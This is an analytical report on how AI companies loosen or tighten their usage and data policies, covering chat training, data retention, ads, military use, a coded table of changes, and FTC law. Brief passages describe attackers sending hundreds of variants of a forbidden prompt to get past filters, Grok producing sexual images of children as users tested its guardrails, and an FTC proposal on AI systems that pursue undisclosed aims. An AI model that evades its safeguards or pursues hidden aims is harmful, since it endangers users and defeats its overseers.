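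### Why Anthropic changed its terms

Anthropic said that training on chats would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It justified the five-year retention period by the time it takes to develop a model. Heise reported that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago, and that Anthropic said consistent data over that time makes their behavior more stable.

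The safety reason is partly convincing. Anthropic could already train its filters on flagged chats, but a filter must also be trained on ordinary conversations to recognize what is harmless. Volunteers might have supplied enough of those, however. The development cycle explains why 30 days was too short for training data, but five years is more than twice as long as the cycle Anthropic described.

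Heise attributed Anthropic's decision to intense competition. *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reports that when TechCrunch asked what had prompted the decision, Anthropic only pointed to its blog post. The company's explanation is closer to its critics' than it looks, because Anthropic said it wanted "more capable, useful AI models", which a company needs to compete.

Real conversations were also becoming more valuable. King and colleagues write that developers had already collected as much English text from the web as they could and were paying publishers for more. Customers' chats are an additional source that rivals can't buy. Programming sessions are probably especially useful, since they can show whether a suggested fix worked. Competition is therefore the best available explanation for the change, but it doesn't explain the timing. Rivals had been training on chats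 for years, and no public document shows why Anthropic acted in August 2025.

### What rivals were already doing

King and colleagues provide the best comparison of developers' terms. They collected 28 documents from six US companies, including privacy policies, linked notices and help pages, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They coded the documents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding. The table shows their main results, updated for Anthropic's change.

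| Developer | Trains on chats by default | Clear way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The researchers conclude that all six developers train on chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is thin. Its written policies don't address the question, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may use conversations to improve its services, "including AI models". The paper is also inconsistent about Google. Its table lists a way to opt out, but according to the text, neither Google nor Meta offers a clear one. A footnote also gets Anthropic's change backward, describing it as a move to opt-in.

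These slips don't affect the main finding that Anthropic joined an established practice. Its new terms were still better than some, because users could refuse and Anthropic did not accept anyone under 18, although it did not check ages. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 without explaining whether they treated teenagers' chats differently, so the researchers think those companies probably trained on those chats. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if the teenagers opted in, and Microsoft said it excluded them.

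Companies also label the training switch, which is on by default, with wording that makes refusing feel selfish. OpenAI's label is "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues describe as an appeal to guilt. Anthropic's label, "Help improve Claude", is a similar but milder appeal.

### Business customers get better terms

OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction for business customers two years earlier. Until March 1, 2023, unless customers opted out, it could train on the data they sent through its API, which lets other software use its models. From that date, it trained on this data only if the customer opted in, and kept it for 30 days by default.

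This change tightened the policy, and the commercial reason is clear. OpenAI announced it when it released the model behind ChatGPT to developers, and a company is unlikely to build a product on a service that may learn from its customers' records. That May, Altman told CNBC that customers clearly did not want OpenAI to train on their data. Tao and colleagues mention a real case, in which Samsung restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT after a leak of sensitive company code.

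OpenAI did not give consumers the same default. Two weeks after the API change, it revised its privacy policy to list "User Content", such as personal information in prompts and uploaded files, among the data it collects. King and colleagues call the result a "two-tiered system", in which organizations get privacy automatically and the public has to request it, where that is possible. Anthropic made the same division in its 2025 terms.

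A later dispute at Anthropic shows how much influence business customers have. Some had "zero data retention" arrangements, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or Claude's answers. On June 9, 2026, the company began requiring 30-day retention for all use of its most powerful models, starting with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Customers could keep the old arrangement for other models, so Anthropic did not break its existing promise, but it refused to extend it to the new models.

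Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gave a specific safety reason. Some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that checks each request and then discards it can miss the pattern. Anthropic said its staff would see a conversation only if its systems flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing.

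Many customers, especially in regulated industries, said they could not use the models on those terms. Anthropic replaced the rule on September 1, 12 weeks after it took effect. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a new system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, after talks that included every US bank that regulators consider systemically important. The conversations stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys, and Anthropic's automated systems scan them there. The system sends warnings to the customer's security team, and Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything.

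CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the change to pushback from businesses. The headline is slightly overstated, because someone still has to store the data. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* adds that OpenAI had introduced a similar option a month earlier, so Anthropic also risked losing these customers to a rival.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retention. This seems inconsistent with its earlier position that safety required retention, though Anthropic may have considered those customers low-risk. The system entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

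No comparable group negotiated for consumers in 2025, and the consumer terms are still in place more than a year later. An important difference is that individuals could refuse training and keep using Claude, while banks could not use Fable 5 without accepting retention. Because the people who cared most about privacy could easily opt out of training, Anthropic probably faced less pressure to change the terms for everyone else.

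Anthropic now says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission "and never will", but it has made no such promise to consumers.

### A court overrides OpenAI's promise to delete chats

OpenAI had promised to erase deleted chats within 30 days, subject to exceptions such as legal obligations. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order came in a lawsuit that The New York Times had filed in 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted to examine ChatGPT's answers for copied material and worried that OpenAI was deleting evidence.

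OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon its privacy commitments to people uninvolved in the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI said it kept the preserved chats separately and that only a small legal and security team could see them. Its obligation to preserve new chats ended on September 26, but it kept the data it had already set aside.

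OpenAI fought the order in court, so this was not a reversal of its own policy. For a user who had deleted a conversation in June, though, the result was much the same as if the company had changed its policy. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored logs of theirs to preserve. A promise not to store data therefore protects customers better than a promise to delete it later, and it was again businesses that could get this protection.

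The case also shows a drawback of Anthropic's longer retention period. Anthropic, too, reserves the right to keep chats "as required by law", and data held for five years can be sought in many more lawsuits than data erased after 30 days. Removing names reduces the harm from disclosure, but it doesn't stop a court from demanding the records.

### Advertising reaches ChatGPT and Meta AI

In May 2024, Altman said at Harvard that he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of ads as a "last resort" for OpenAI's business. In June 2025, he said on the company's podcast that he was not totally against ads, though he thought users would lose trust if advertisers could pay to change ChatGPT's answers.

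OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the United States, and it began on February 9. The ads appeared for adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription. More expensive plans stayed free of ads. OpenAI made several commitments about how the system would work:

- Ads would be labeled, separate from ChatGPT's answers and without influence on them.
- OpenAI would not sell users' data to advertisers or show them conversations. Advertisers would get only totals, such as how many people had seen or clicked an ad.
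- Ads would not appear near sensitive topics, such as health and politics.
- Users could turn off personalization, and free users could avoid ads altogether by accepting fewer messages.

Advertisers don't see users' chats, but OpenAI uses them to choose which ads to show. During the test, it matched ads to the topic of the current conversation and, for users who allowed personalization, to past chats and earlier responses to ads. OpenAI can therefore truthfully say that it doesn't sell conversations, but a user who reads only that could easily miss that it earns money from what the conversations reveal.

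Altman had called ads a last resort, which led people to expect that OpenAI would try other ways of making money first. OpenAI began testing ads less than two years later. This did not quite break a promise, because he had never ruled ads out. OpenAI presented ads as a way to give more people access to its tools with fewer limits. The obvious motive is revenue, because most users pay nothing and OpenAI has to pay for the computing power behind every answer.

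Meta announced on October 1, 2025, that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps, starting on December 16. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see an ad for hiking boots. Meta said it would not target ads using conversations about sensitive subjects, including health, religion, sexual orientation and political views. Users could adjust their ad preferences, but the only way to opt out entirely was to avoid using Meta AI. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, which suggests that privacy law affected where Meta introduced it.

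Meta loosened its policy but didn't reverse any prominent promise. It makes nearly all its money from advertising, so the change added a new source of information to its existing business.

Both companies' exclusions depend on what counts as sensitive. Jennifer King, the Stanford study's lead author, gave Stanford Report the example of someone who asks a chatbot for heart-friendly recipes. The system could infer that this person has a health problem and start showing ads for medication. A rule against using conversations about health might prevent that, but the company might instead classify the request as cooking. Outsiders can't see how OpenAI and Meta classify such requests.

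Anthropic, for its part, repeated in July 2026 that Claude "remains ad-free".

### When companies revise their privacy policies

Tao and colleagues' study of privacy policies is the best attempt to test what drives such changes across the industry. The researchers gathered the 74 policy versions and 115 supplementary documents, covering 11 providers. They left out Google's and Meta's main privacy policies, which cover many products besides AI, and used the companies' AI notices instead. Two of the researchers sorted each edit by subject and agreed on 92.8 percent of them before discussing the rest.

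The largest share of edits concerned what data a provider collects and why. Sections for particular audiences, such as Californians or Europeans, also changed often. Providers tended to expand the data they could use for training, most often by adding publicly available information from the internet.

Some of the smaller edits weakened earlier assurances. In May 2025, Mistral deleted its promise to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to de-identify data before training on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both added that they might re-identify information if necessary or if the law required it. In its European policy, OpenAI made a statement about aggregating data firmer by removing the word "may", but later put the word back. Few users would notice edits like these, and none required a pop-up notice.

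In the study, revisions linked to new products usually appeared at about the same time as the launch, while those linked to regulators came later. That makes sense, because a company plans its own launches but has to interpret a regulator's demands. Most events affected only the company involved.

Timing is especially weak evidence in OpenAI's case, because the dataset has 22 versions of its policy between February 2021 and June 2025, an average of one every two and a half months. At that rate, a revision would follow fairly soon after almost any event the researchers picked, and they did not check how often revisions would have matched randomly chosen dates.

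The content of an edit can be better evidence. The disclosures OpenAI added after Italy's ban covered its legal grounds for processing data, the use of that data for training, and children's consent. They addressed the regulator's complaints closely enough that coincidence is unlikely. Italy later fined the company €15 million.

The study classifies edits by subject, not by whether they gave the company more freedom or less, so it doesn't show whether policies became looser or stricter overall. It also misses the most important change, Anthropic's announcement that it would train on consumers' chats, because the last Anthropic policy in the dataset dates from May 2025, three months earlier. No regulator had demanded that decision, and Anthropic did not tie it to any new product.

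## What the cases have in common and what predicts a reversal

No published dataset shows which rules AI companies later loosened. Klyman recorded the bans that existed in April 2024 but did not follow them over time. The table below lists the main changes since 2018. The coding is original to this report and depends on judgments that another reader might make differently.

"Rival first" means that a competitor already had similar terms. "Gain" means that an identifiable buyer or source of revenue stood to benefit.

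| Company and subject | Date | Direction | Form | Life of old rule | How it came out | Rival first | Gain | Outside pressure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: weapons and surveillance | Jun 2018 | Tightening | New pledge | No public rule | Announced | No | No | Staff protest | Concrete standards |
| OpenAI: training on business data | Mar 2023 | Tightening | Default | Unknown | Announced | Unclear | Yes | Business customers | Customers' wishes |
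| Google: election questions | Dec 2023 | Tightening | Product setting | No earlier limit | Announced | Unclear | No | Coming elections | Caution |
| Mistral: two data assurances | Dec 2023, May 2025 | Loosening | Deletion | Unknown | Researchers | Unclear | Unclear | None known | None found |
| OpenAI: military use | Jan 2024 | Loosening | Deletion | 2–3 years | Press | No | Yes | None known | Clarity, security work |
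| Anthropic: campaigning by anyone | Jun 2024 | Tightening | Wider ban | 9 months | Published policy | Yes | No | Coming election | Unknown risks |
| Anthropic: foreign intelligence analysis | Jun 2024 | Loosening | Exception | Unknown | Announced | Yes | Yes | None known | Adequate safeguards |
| Meta: military use | Nov 2024 | Loosening | Exception | Under 16 months | Announced | Yes | Yes | None known | Allied security |
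| Google: usage policy | Dec 2024 | Loosening | General exceptions | 21 months | Announced | Unclear | Unclear | None known | Simpler wording |
| Google: weapons and surveillance | Feb 2025 | Loosening | Deletion | 6 years 8 months | Post omitted the deletion | Yes | Yes | None documented | Democratic leadership in AI |
| OpenAI: erotica in some contexts | Feb 2025 | Loosening | Narrower ban | 9 months | Published rules | Yes | Possibly | User requests | Intellectual freedom |
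| xAI: "Spicy" images | Jul 2025 | Loosening | Product setting | No ban known | Product launch | Unclear | Possibly | None known | None found |
| Meta: romantic chats with children | Aug 2025 | Tightening | Internal rule | Unknown | Press | Unclear | No | Press | An error |
| Anthropic: training on consumer chats | Aug 2025 | Loosening | Default | At least 1 year | Announced | Yes | Yes | None known | Better and safer models |
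| Anthropic: campaign writing, lobbying | Sep 2025 | Loosening | Narrower ban | 15 months | Announced | Yes | Possibly | User complaints | User feedback |
| OpenAI: erotica for adults | Oct 2025 to Mar 2026 | Loosening, withdrawn | Planned change | Old rule survived | Announced | Yes | Yes | Advisers, staff, investors | Adult freedom, then research |
| Meta: chats used for ads | Dec 2025 | Loosening | New data use | No clear promise | Announced | Unclear | Yes | None known | Better recommendations |
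| xAI: undressing real people | Jan 2026 | Tightening | Product setting | 16 days | Announced after exposure | Yes | No | Regulators, press | Zero tolerance |
| Anthropic: offensive cyber operations | By Jan 2026 | Loosening | Exception | Up to 19 months | Court ruling | Unclear | Yes | Pentagon | None public |
| OpenAI: ads in ChatGPT | Feb 2026 | Loosening | New data use | 21 months | Announced | Yes | Yes | None known | Wider access |
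| OpenAI: "all lawful" military use | Feb 2026 | Loosening | Probable exception | 2 years | Announced | Yes | Yes | Pentagon | De-escalation |
| OpenAI: surveillance terms | Mar 2026 | Tightening | Contract | 3 days | Announced | Yes | No | Public criticism | Rushed first version |
| Google: "any lawful" military use | Apr 2026 | Loosening | Probable exception | 3 years | Press | Yes | Yes | Pentagon | Standard terms |
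| Anthropic: 30-day retention, top models | Jun 2026 | Loosening | New condition | Unknown | Announced | Unclear | No | None known | Detecting attacks |
| Anthropic: same rule replaced | Sep 2026 | Tightening | Product design | 12 weeks | Announced | Yes | Yes | Business customers | Customers' needs |
| OpenAI: definition of campaigning | By 2026 | Loosening | Narrower ban | Unknown | Help page | Yes | Possibly | None known | None found |
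| Anthropic: voter targeting | Nov 2026 | Loosening | Deletion | 14 months | Update announced | Yes | Possibly | None known | Refined rules |
| OpenAI: police use, resale of access | Nov 2026 | Tightening | Approval required | Unknown | Announced | Unclear | No | None known | Clarity |

Nineteen of the 28 changes are loosenings, counting the withdrawn plan for erotica. Eleven of the 19 clearly stood to benefit a buyer or source of revenue, and five more possibly did. The same is true of only two of the nine tightenings, and both times business customers wanted more privacy.

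Companies announced most of the changes that loosened their policies, but they were less open about military use. Of the seven changes that loosened military restrictions, two became public through the press and one through a court ruling, while Google's 2025 post did not mention the deletion.

Google rewrote its usage policy in December 2024. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, it wrote that the update "does not introduce any new policies", but added that it now allowed some exceptions. The *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) had one main exception, for sexually explicit material with a scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purpose. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) allows exceptions to any of its rules, including "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". Seven weeks later, Google replaced its pledge on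 weapons and surveillance with a similar test.

Both versions also ban tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Google's 2026 Pentagon contract therefore looks like an exception to a three-year-old rule, and the table codes it that way.

### Rules that companies have kept

A list of changes can't test any predictor by itself, because the same conditions may also have been present when rules stayed the same. The obvious comparison is with the bans on child sexual abuse material and biological weapons. The older policies for this comparison include OpenAI's from February 2023, Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and xAI's from December 2024. The current ones include Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) and xAI's policy, which it now publishes under the name SpaceXSI (2026).

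| Company | Texts compared | Child sexual abuse material | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Feb 2023, Nov 2026 | Kept; now also names grooming, sextortion and AI-generated material | Not named in 2023; now named |
| Anthropic | Jun 2024, Nov 2026 | Kept; now also names AI-generated material and fictional settings | Covered by a general weapons ban in 2024; now named |
| Google | Mar 2023, Dec 2024 | Kept | Never named; a ban on instructions for making illegal substances covers part of it |
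| Meta | Llama 2, Llama 4 | Kept in nearly the same words | Not named for Llama 2; now cites the US biological weapons law |
| xAI | Dec 2024, Aug 2026 | Kept | Kept in the same words |

No company has loosened its ban on child abuse material or biological weapons, and most have added detail. Google's exceptions clause covers the child abuse rule if read literally, but the law would still forbid the material. Scientists have legitimate reasons to ask questions close to what the biological weapons rule forbids, so Anthropic has a program that lets approved life scientists use Claude with adjusted filters, while the ban stays in place.

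xAI's ban on sexualizing children counts as kept even though Grok appeared to violate it, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported. By August 2026, the company had added an explicit ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons".

A company can also change what it allows without changing the policy text. Meta's Llama 4 policy, from 2025, forbids "military, warfare" uses, even though Meta had opened Llama to defense agencies months earlier. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the policy prohibits what they want to do. Anyone who coded only the policy text would record the military ban as intact.

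Some bans on lawful activity have also lasted. Anthropic's June 2024 policy had four clauses against sexually explicit content, including one against "erotic chats", and all four are unchanged in the current version. Google has kept its ban on sexually explicit content since 2023. These rules make a more useful comparison than the ban on child abuse material, because both companies could legally drop them.

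### Counting rules with and without a large buyer

The best predictor of a reversal may be the presence of large legitimate buyers, meaning lawful organizations with substantial budgets that want to do what the rule forbids. To test this, we count each company's rule on each subject once, as "loosened" if the company deleted it, narrowed it or made an exception to it, and as "kept" otherwise. We exclude data rules because they bind the company itself, not its customers.

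Seven rules had such a buyer:

- the military restrictions at OpenAI, Meta and Google, all loosened
- Anthropic's restrictions on intelligence and cyber work, loosened
- Anthropic's two remaining military limits, kept and counted as one rule
- the campaign bans at Anthropic, loosened, and OpenAI, kept

Twelve bans had none: the child abuse bans at five companies, the biological weapons bans at the four that name such weapons, and the sexual content bans at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Demand for sexual content comes mainly from individuals. Of the 12, only OpenAI's sexual content ban has loosened.

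| | Loosened | Kept | Share loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large legitimate buyer | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| No such buyer | 1 | 11 | 8% |

OpenAI's campaign ban is a doubtful case. It counts as kept because OpenAI still prohibits campaign messages at scale and voter targeting, but the company now lets people draft speeches, which its 2024 wording prohibited. If the ban counts as loosened, the loosened share in the top row rises from 71 to 86 percent. Political campaigns may also be too small a buyer to belong in the top row. Moving both campaign bans to the bottom row still leaves a gap, with 80 percent loosened in the top row and 14 percent in the bottom row.

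The comparison group is a more serious problem. Nine of the 11 kept rules in the bottom row concern child abuse material and biological weapons, which are illegal as well as unprofitable. Without those nine, companies loosened five of the seven rules with a large buyer and one of the three without. If the six loosened rules had been picked at random from those ten, at least five would have had a large buyer one time in three. The count therefore can't separate the effect of a buyer from the effect of the law.

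OpenAI's February 2023 policy provides a partial check because it listed 14 disallowed uses that no journalist had picked for being newsworthy. One, activity with a "high risk of economic harm", is too vague to trace, but the other 13 can be compared with OpenAI's November 2026 policy.

| Rules from 2023 | Loosened by 2026 | Roughly intact in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had lawful customers | Physical harm (which came to include military use); adult content and dating apps; health advice; high-risk government decisions | Campaigning; legal advice; financial advice |
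| Had few or none | None | Illegal activity; child abuse material; hateful or violent content; malware; fraud; privacy violations |

Four of the seven rules with lawful customers loosened, and none of the other six did. The health rule changed a great deal. In 2023, OpenAI disallowed telling people that they have or do not have a certain health condition. It now restricts tools that offer advice requiring a license "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", and it has launched a health product. The law again favors the other six rules, and the evidence comes from only one company, but the pattern also appears in rules that few people were watching.

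Anthropic's policy has changed in similar ways. The 2024 version prohibited multi-level marketing and payday loans by name. The current one names only pyramid schemes and predatory lending, which leaves more room for lawful companies in those industries. The 2024 version also barred any official law enforcement use apart from office work and searches for missing people. The current version instead lists specific prohibitions and expressly permits legal research by police. The 2024 and 2026 texts therefore differ on law enforcement, although Anthropic said in 2025 that its new wording on the subject changed nothing.

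### How well each driver fits

A rival already had similar terms in 12 of the 19 loosenings, but this is weak evidence that competition caused them, because policies vary so much between companies that almost any lawful use is allowed by some rival. OpenAI kept its campaign ban although Google and Meta had never had one, and Anthropic kept its sexual content ban after xAI released its "Spicy" mode, which, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, removed protections against adult content. OpenAI also deleted its military ban before any major rival had changed its own military policy. Competition seems to matter most when companies want the same customer, as OpenAI, Google and xAI did with the Pentagon in 2026.

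Revenue fits more cases than any other driver, including the advertising changes and most of the military ones. It also explains both cases where companies tightened their policies for business customers. The clearest exceptions are Anthropic's two military limits and its 30-day retention rule, all of which put revenue at risk.

Government demand accounts for all seven cases in which a company loosened its rules on military use, but it did not lead Anthropic to drop its last two limits. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of revenue, though the prototype contracts were small enough that access and political goodwill may have mattered more than the payments.

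OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all loosened their military rules before Trump returned to office, so the change of administration explains less than it might seem to. Politics better explains the broad contract terms of 2026.

Pressure from regulators mostly predicts tightening, as with the limits on Grok, though a reporter's questions were enough to make Meta tighten its policy. No loosening in the table followed a regulator's demand.

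Staff protest led to Google's pledge in 2018 and probably helped to stop OpenAI's plan for erotica, but it did not stop Google's classified contract. Internal objections seem to work best when the change is unfinished or the product would earn little.

The remaining possible explanation is that companies learn from experience. This fits Anthropic's 2025 revision of its campaign rules and its later section on deception, but not Google's 2025 deletion of its pledge as well, because Google did not cite anything it had learned from applying it.

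### Limits of the comparison

The table has only 28 rows, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for 17 of them. Most rows are there because somebody reported the change. Reporters are more likely to notice a company opening its models to the military than one dropping a line about payday loans, so the table probably overstates the role of large, controversial buyers.

The changes also influenced one another. The Pentagon made the same demand of all its AI suppliers in January 2026, and each company could see what the others had accepted. The four loosened military rules in the two-by-two count may therefore reflect one shift in the market more than four separate decisions. A significance test on all 19 rules would treat them as independent and make the result look stronger than it is.

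Most of the motives are inferred from timing, and hindsight also biases the coding. A buyer is easy to identify once a contract exists. If a company quietly kept a rule that blocked an equally large buyer, that rule might end up in the "no buyer" row because the sale never happened. This bias would be smaller if people coded the buyers without knowing which rules had changed.

### Commercial pressure or learning

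Critics of the companies see rules giving way once they become expensive. On this view, a company adopts a broad ban when it has no customers to lose, takes credit for it, and drops it when a buyer appears. Klyman's survey offers some indirect support. Developers of downloadable models averaged 24.5 prohibited uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed ones. Klyman suggests that one reason may be cost, since a developer that can't enforce a ban against individual users gives up less by writing it. (Other explanations include standardized licenses and differences in which developers have policies at all.)

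The companies describe the same reversals as corrections. OpenAI's policy has a paragraph headed "We update as we learn", and its early changelog partly supports this account. In February 2021, the company clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts, which almost nobody would now consider dangerous. Until October 2022, developers also needed OpenAI to approve their applications. In November 2022, OpenAI dropped its registration requirement and began relying on automated and manual monitoring instead. These changes came before ChatGPT and before OpenAI had much competition, though looser rules also brought in more developers.

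A small edit to Anthropic's rule on child abuse is better evidence of learning. The 2024 policy banned using Claude to "facilitate or depict child abuse of any form", which would have covered a survivor's memoir or a novel about a violent parent. The current version bans facilitating abuse but no longer mentions depicting it, and separate clauses still prohibit any sexual content involving minors. No large customer stood to gain from the change, which removed roughly the part of the old wording that was wrong.

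The learning account is less able to explain how companies treat safety researchers, who do legitimate work that usage policies can block and bring in little revenue. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, and OpenAI's current policy still bans "unsolicited safety testing". Companies have a reasonable excuse, because a researcher probing a model's defenses can look like an attacker, and Anthropic permits security testing with the system owner's authorization. But if companies were simply correcting overbroad rules as they found them, researchers should have benefited sooner.

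The two accounts overlap, because when a blocked customer complains, the company learns something about its rule and also loses a sale. The evidence so far suggests that money strongly influences which rules companies reconsider. Learning may have more influence on how they rewrite those rules, at least when they narrow a ban instead of deleting it.

Records from before a change would best distinguish between the accounts. A company that had learned a rule was too broad should be able to show how often the rule blocked harmless requests and how much misuse it prevented. Anthropic has published figures of this kind for elections. In one week, about 0.51 percent of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked Claude whom or what to vote for. But the company published these figures on October 14, 2026, six days after announcing that year's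 revision and more than a year after announcing that it would allow campaign writing, so they don't show what it knew when it made either decision.

The size of a change is also evidence of why a company made it. A company that changes a policy because it has learned something should make an edit that matches the problem, as with the clause on depicting abuse. OpenAI's deletion of its whole military ban went well beyond the problem the company described.

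If a company tightened its policy and lost significant revenue by doing so, that would be stronger evidence than any of these, because commercial pressure could not easily explain it. So far, companies that restored or added limits have usually given up little revenue or faced heavy outside pressure. A stronger case would be if Anthropic found that campaigns were using Claude to make inconsistent promises to different voters, and brought back its targeting ban while those campaigns were paying customers and no regulator was asking for it.

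## How far the restrictions now in force can be trusted

Anyone relying on a restriction today needs to know what would stop the company from dropping it. A restriction is more credible if dropping it would hurt the company, if other people would notice, or if the company can't change it alone. AI companies' restrictions take different forms, which vary a good deal in all three respects.

| Form | Cost of breaking it | Would outsiders notice? | Who else must agree? |
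|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Criticism, perhaps lost customers | If the wording changes, but not if the company grants a private exception | Nobody |
| Customer contract | Damages or a lost customer | Rarely | The customer |
| Technical block | Usually little | Only by testing the product | Usually nobody |
| Corporate structure | A dispute with directors or trustees | Sometimes | Directors or trustees |
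| Law | Fines or court orders | If a regulator investigates or the law requires disclosure | Legislators, regulators or judges |

A contract protects a company's promise only if the other party wants the promise kept, so some contracts are weaker than they look in this table. Banks that negotiated to keep their data in their own cloud storage would object at once if Anthropic began copying it. But the Pentagon would gladly release Anthropic or OpenAI from the limits on its own use of Claude or ChatGPT, and the people those limits protect are not parties to the contracts.

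Technical blocks are similarly weak, because most of them restrict only users, and the company can switch them off without telling anyone. They are much stronger when the company itself gives up an ability. For example, when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in 2025, OpenAI had nothing to preserve for the customers whose data it never stored.

Corporate structure can slow policy changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, requires the board to approve any revision "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's version history, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These powers should help the trustees find out about problems, but being consulted does not let them veto a revision.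 The approval rule also doesn't cover the usage policy, which contains most of the restrictions on customers.

### What happened when the chemical industry regulated itself

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a well-known example of promises without penalties. The industry's reputation in the United States collapsed in the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, its main trade association created the program and required every member to adopt it. The program had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered what procedures a company should have but set no limits on pollution. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

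*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program had reduced pollution. It used the toxic emissions that factories must report to a federal register, and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. It compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. The data covered 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the program took effect.

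Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than nonmembers. The second result is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter model that controls for fixed differences between companies. The safer conclusion is that Responsible Care did not detectably reduce its members' emissions, which is still a poor result for a program meant to do so. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before.

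King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry, whose self-regulatory body was backed by a federal regulator. Twice, that body gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people independent of the industry who can check what its members do.

Responsible Care's later history fits this suggestion. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the industry added outside verification and a way to discipline members after the study, and that newer research "seems to suggest" these changes helped. This is weaker evidence than the original study, because King is partly describing the influence of his own work and several things changed at once.

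Chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, so each was tempted to leave the effort to others. An AI company that breaks its own published promise takes most of the blame itself, which should make it more careful. But King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required factories to report emissions. No public register shows how often customers use Claude or ChatGPT for something the rules forbid, or how many customers have exceptions. Outsiders therefore know less about AI companies' compliance than they knew about chemical plants in 1990.

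### What the law adds

AI companies reserve the right to change their terms, usually with 30 days' notice, and in most cases American law lets them. The main exception is data a company has already collected. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has used it to enforce privacy promises for more than 20 years.

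The FTC's first case about a changed privacy policy involved Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading lessons. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent, but began doing so in April 2003. Two months later it rewrote its policy to allow this, and kept renting out information it had collected under the old one. The settlement required Gateway to get customers' active consent before sharing that older information. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," an official said in the FTC's announcement. The financial penalty was only the $4,608 Gateway had earned from the rentals.

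The FTC applied the same idea to AI in *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a blog post about companies that quietly change their terms. The agency warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" (quoted in The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies*, 2025).

That post was a nonbinding warning, and the agency's leadership has since changed. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported that the FTC had removed at least three AI posts from its previous chair's tenure. But removing a post doesn't change the statute, and the agency still brings cases of this kind. In March 2026 it settled with OkCupid, a dating app it had accused of violating its own privacy policy by sharing users' photos and locations with another company (Inside Privacy, *FTC Alleges OkCupid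 Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice*). The settlement bars further misrepresentations but requires no payment or data deletion, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. A company that broke a privacy promise might reasonably expect a similar outcome.

The FTC has become less willing to restrict AI products because of what users might do with them. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the agency canceled an order in December 2025 against Rytr, an AI writing service that people could use to produce fake reviews. The agency still pursues companies that make false claims about their products. In July 2026 it proposed guidance on AI systems that pursue undisclosed aims at the expense of accuracy. Under the proposal, a company can change what users expect through clear disclosure, but it can't bury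 that disclosure in its terms of service.

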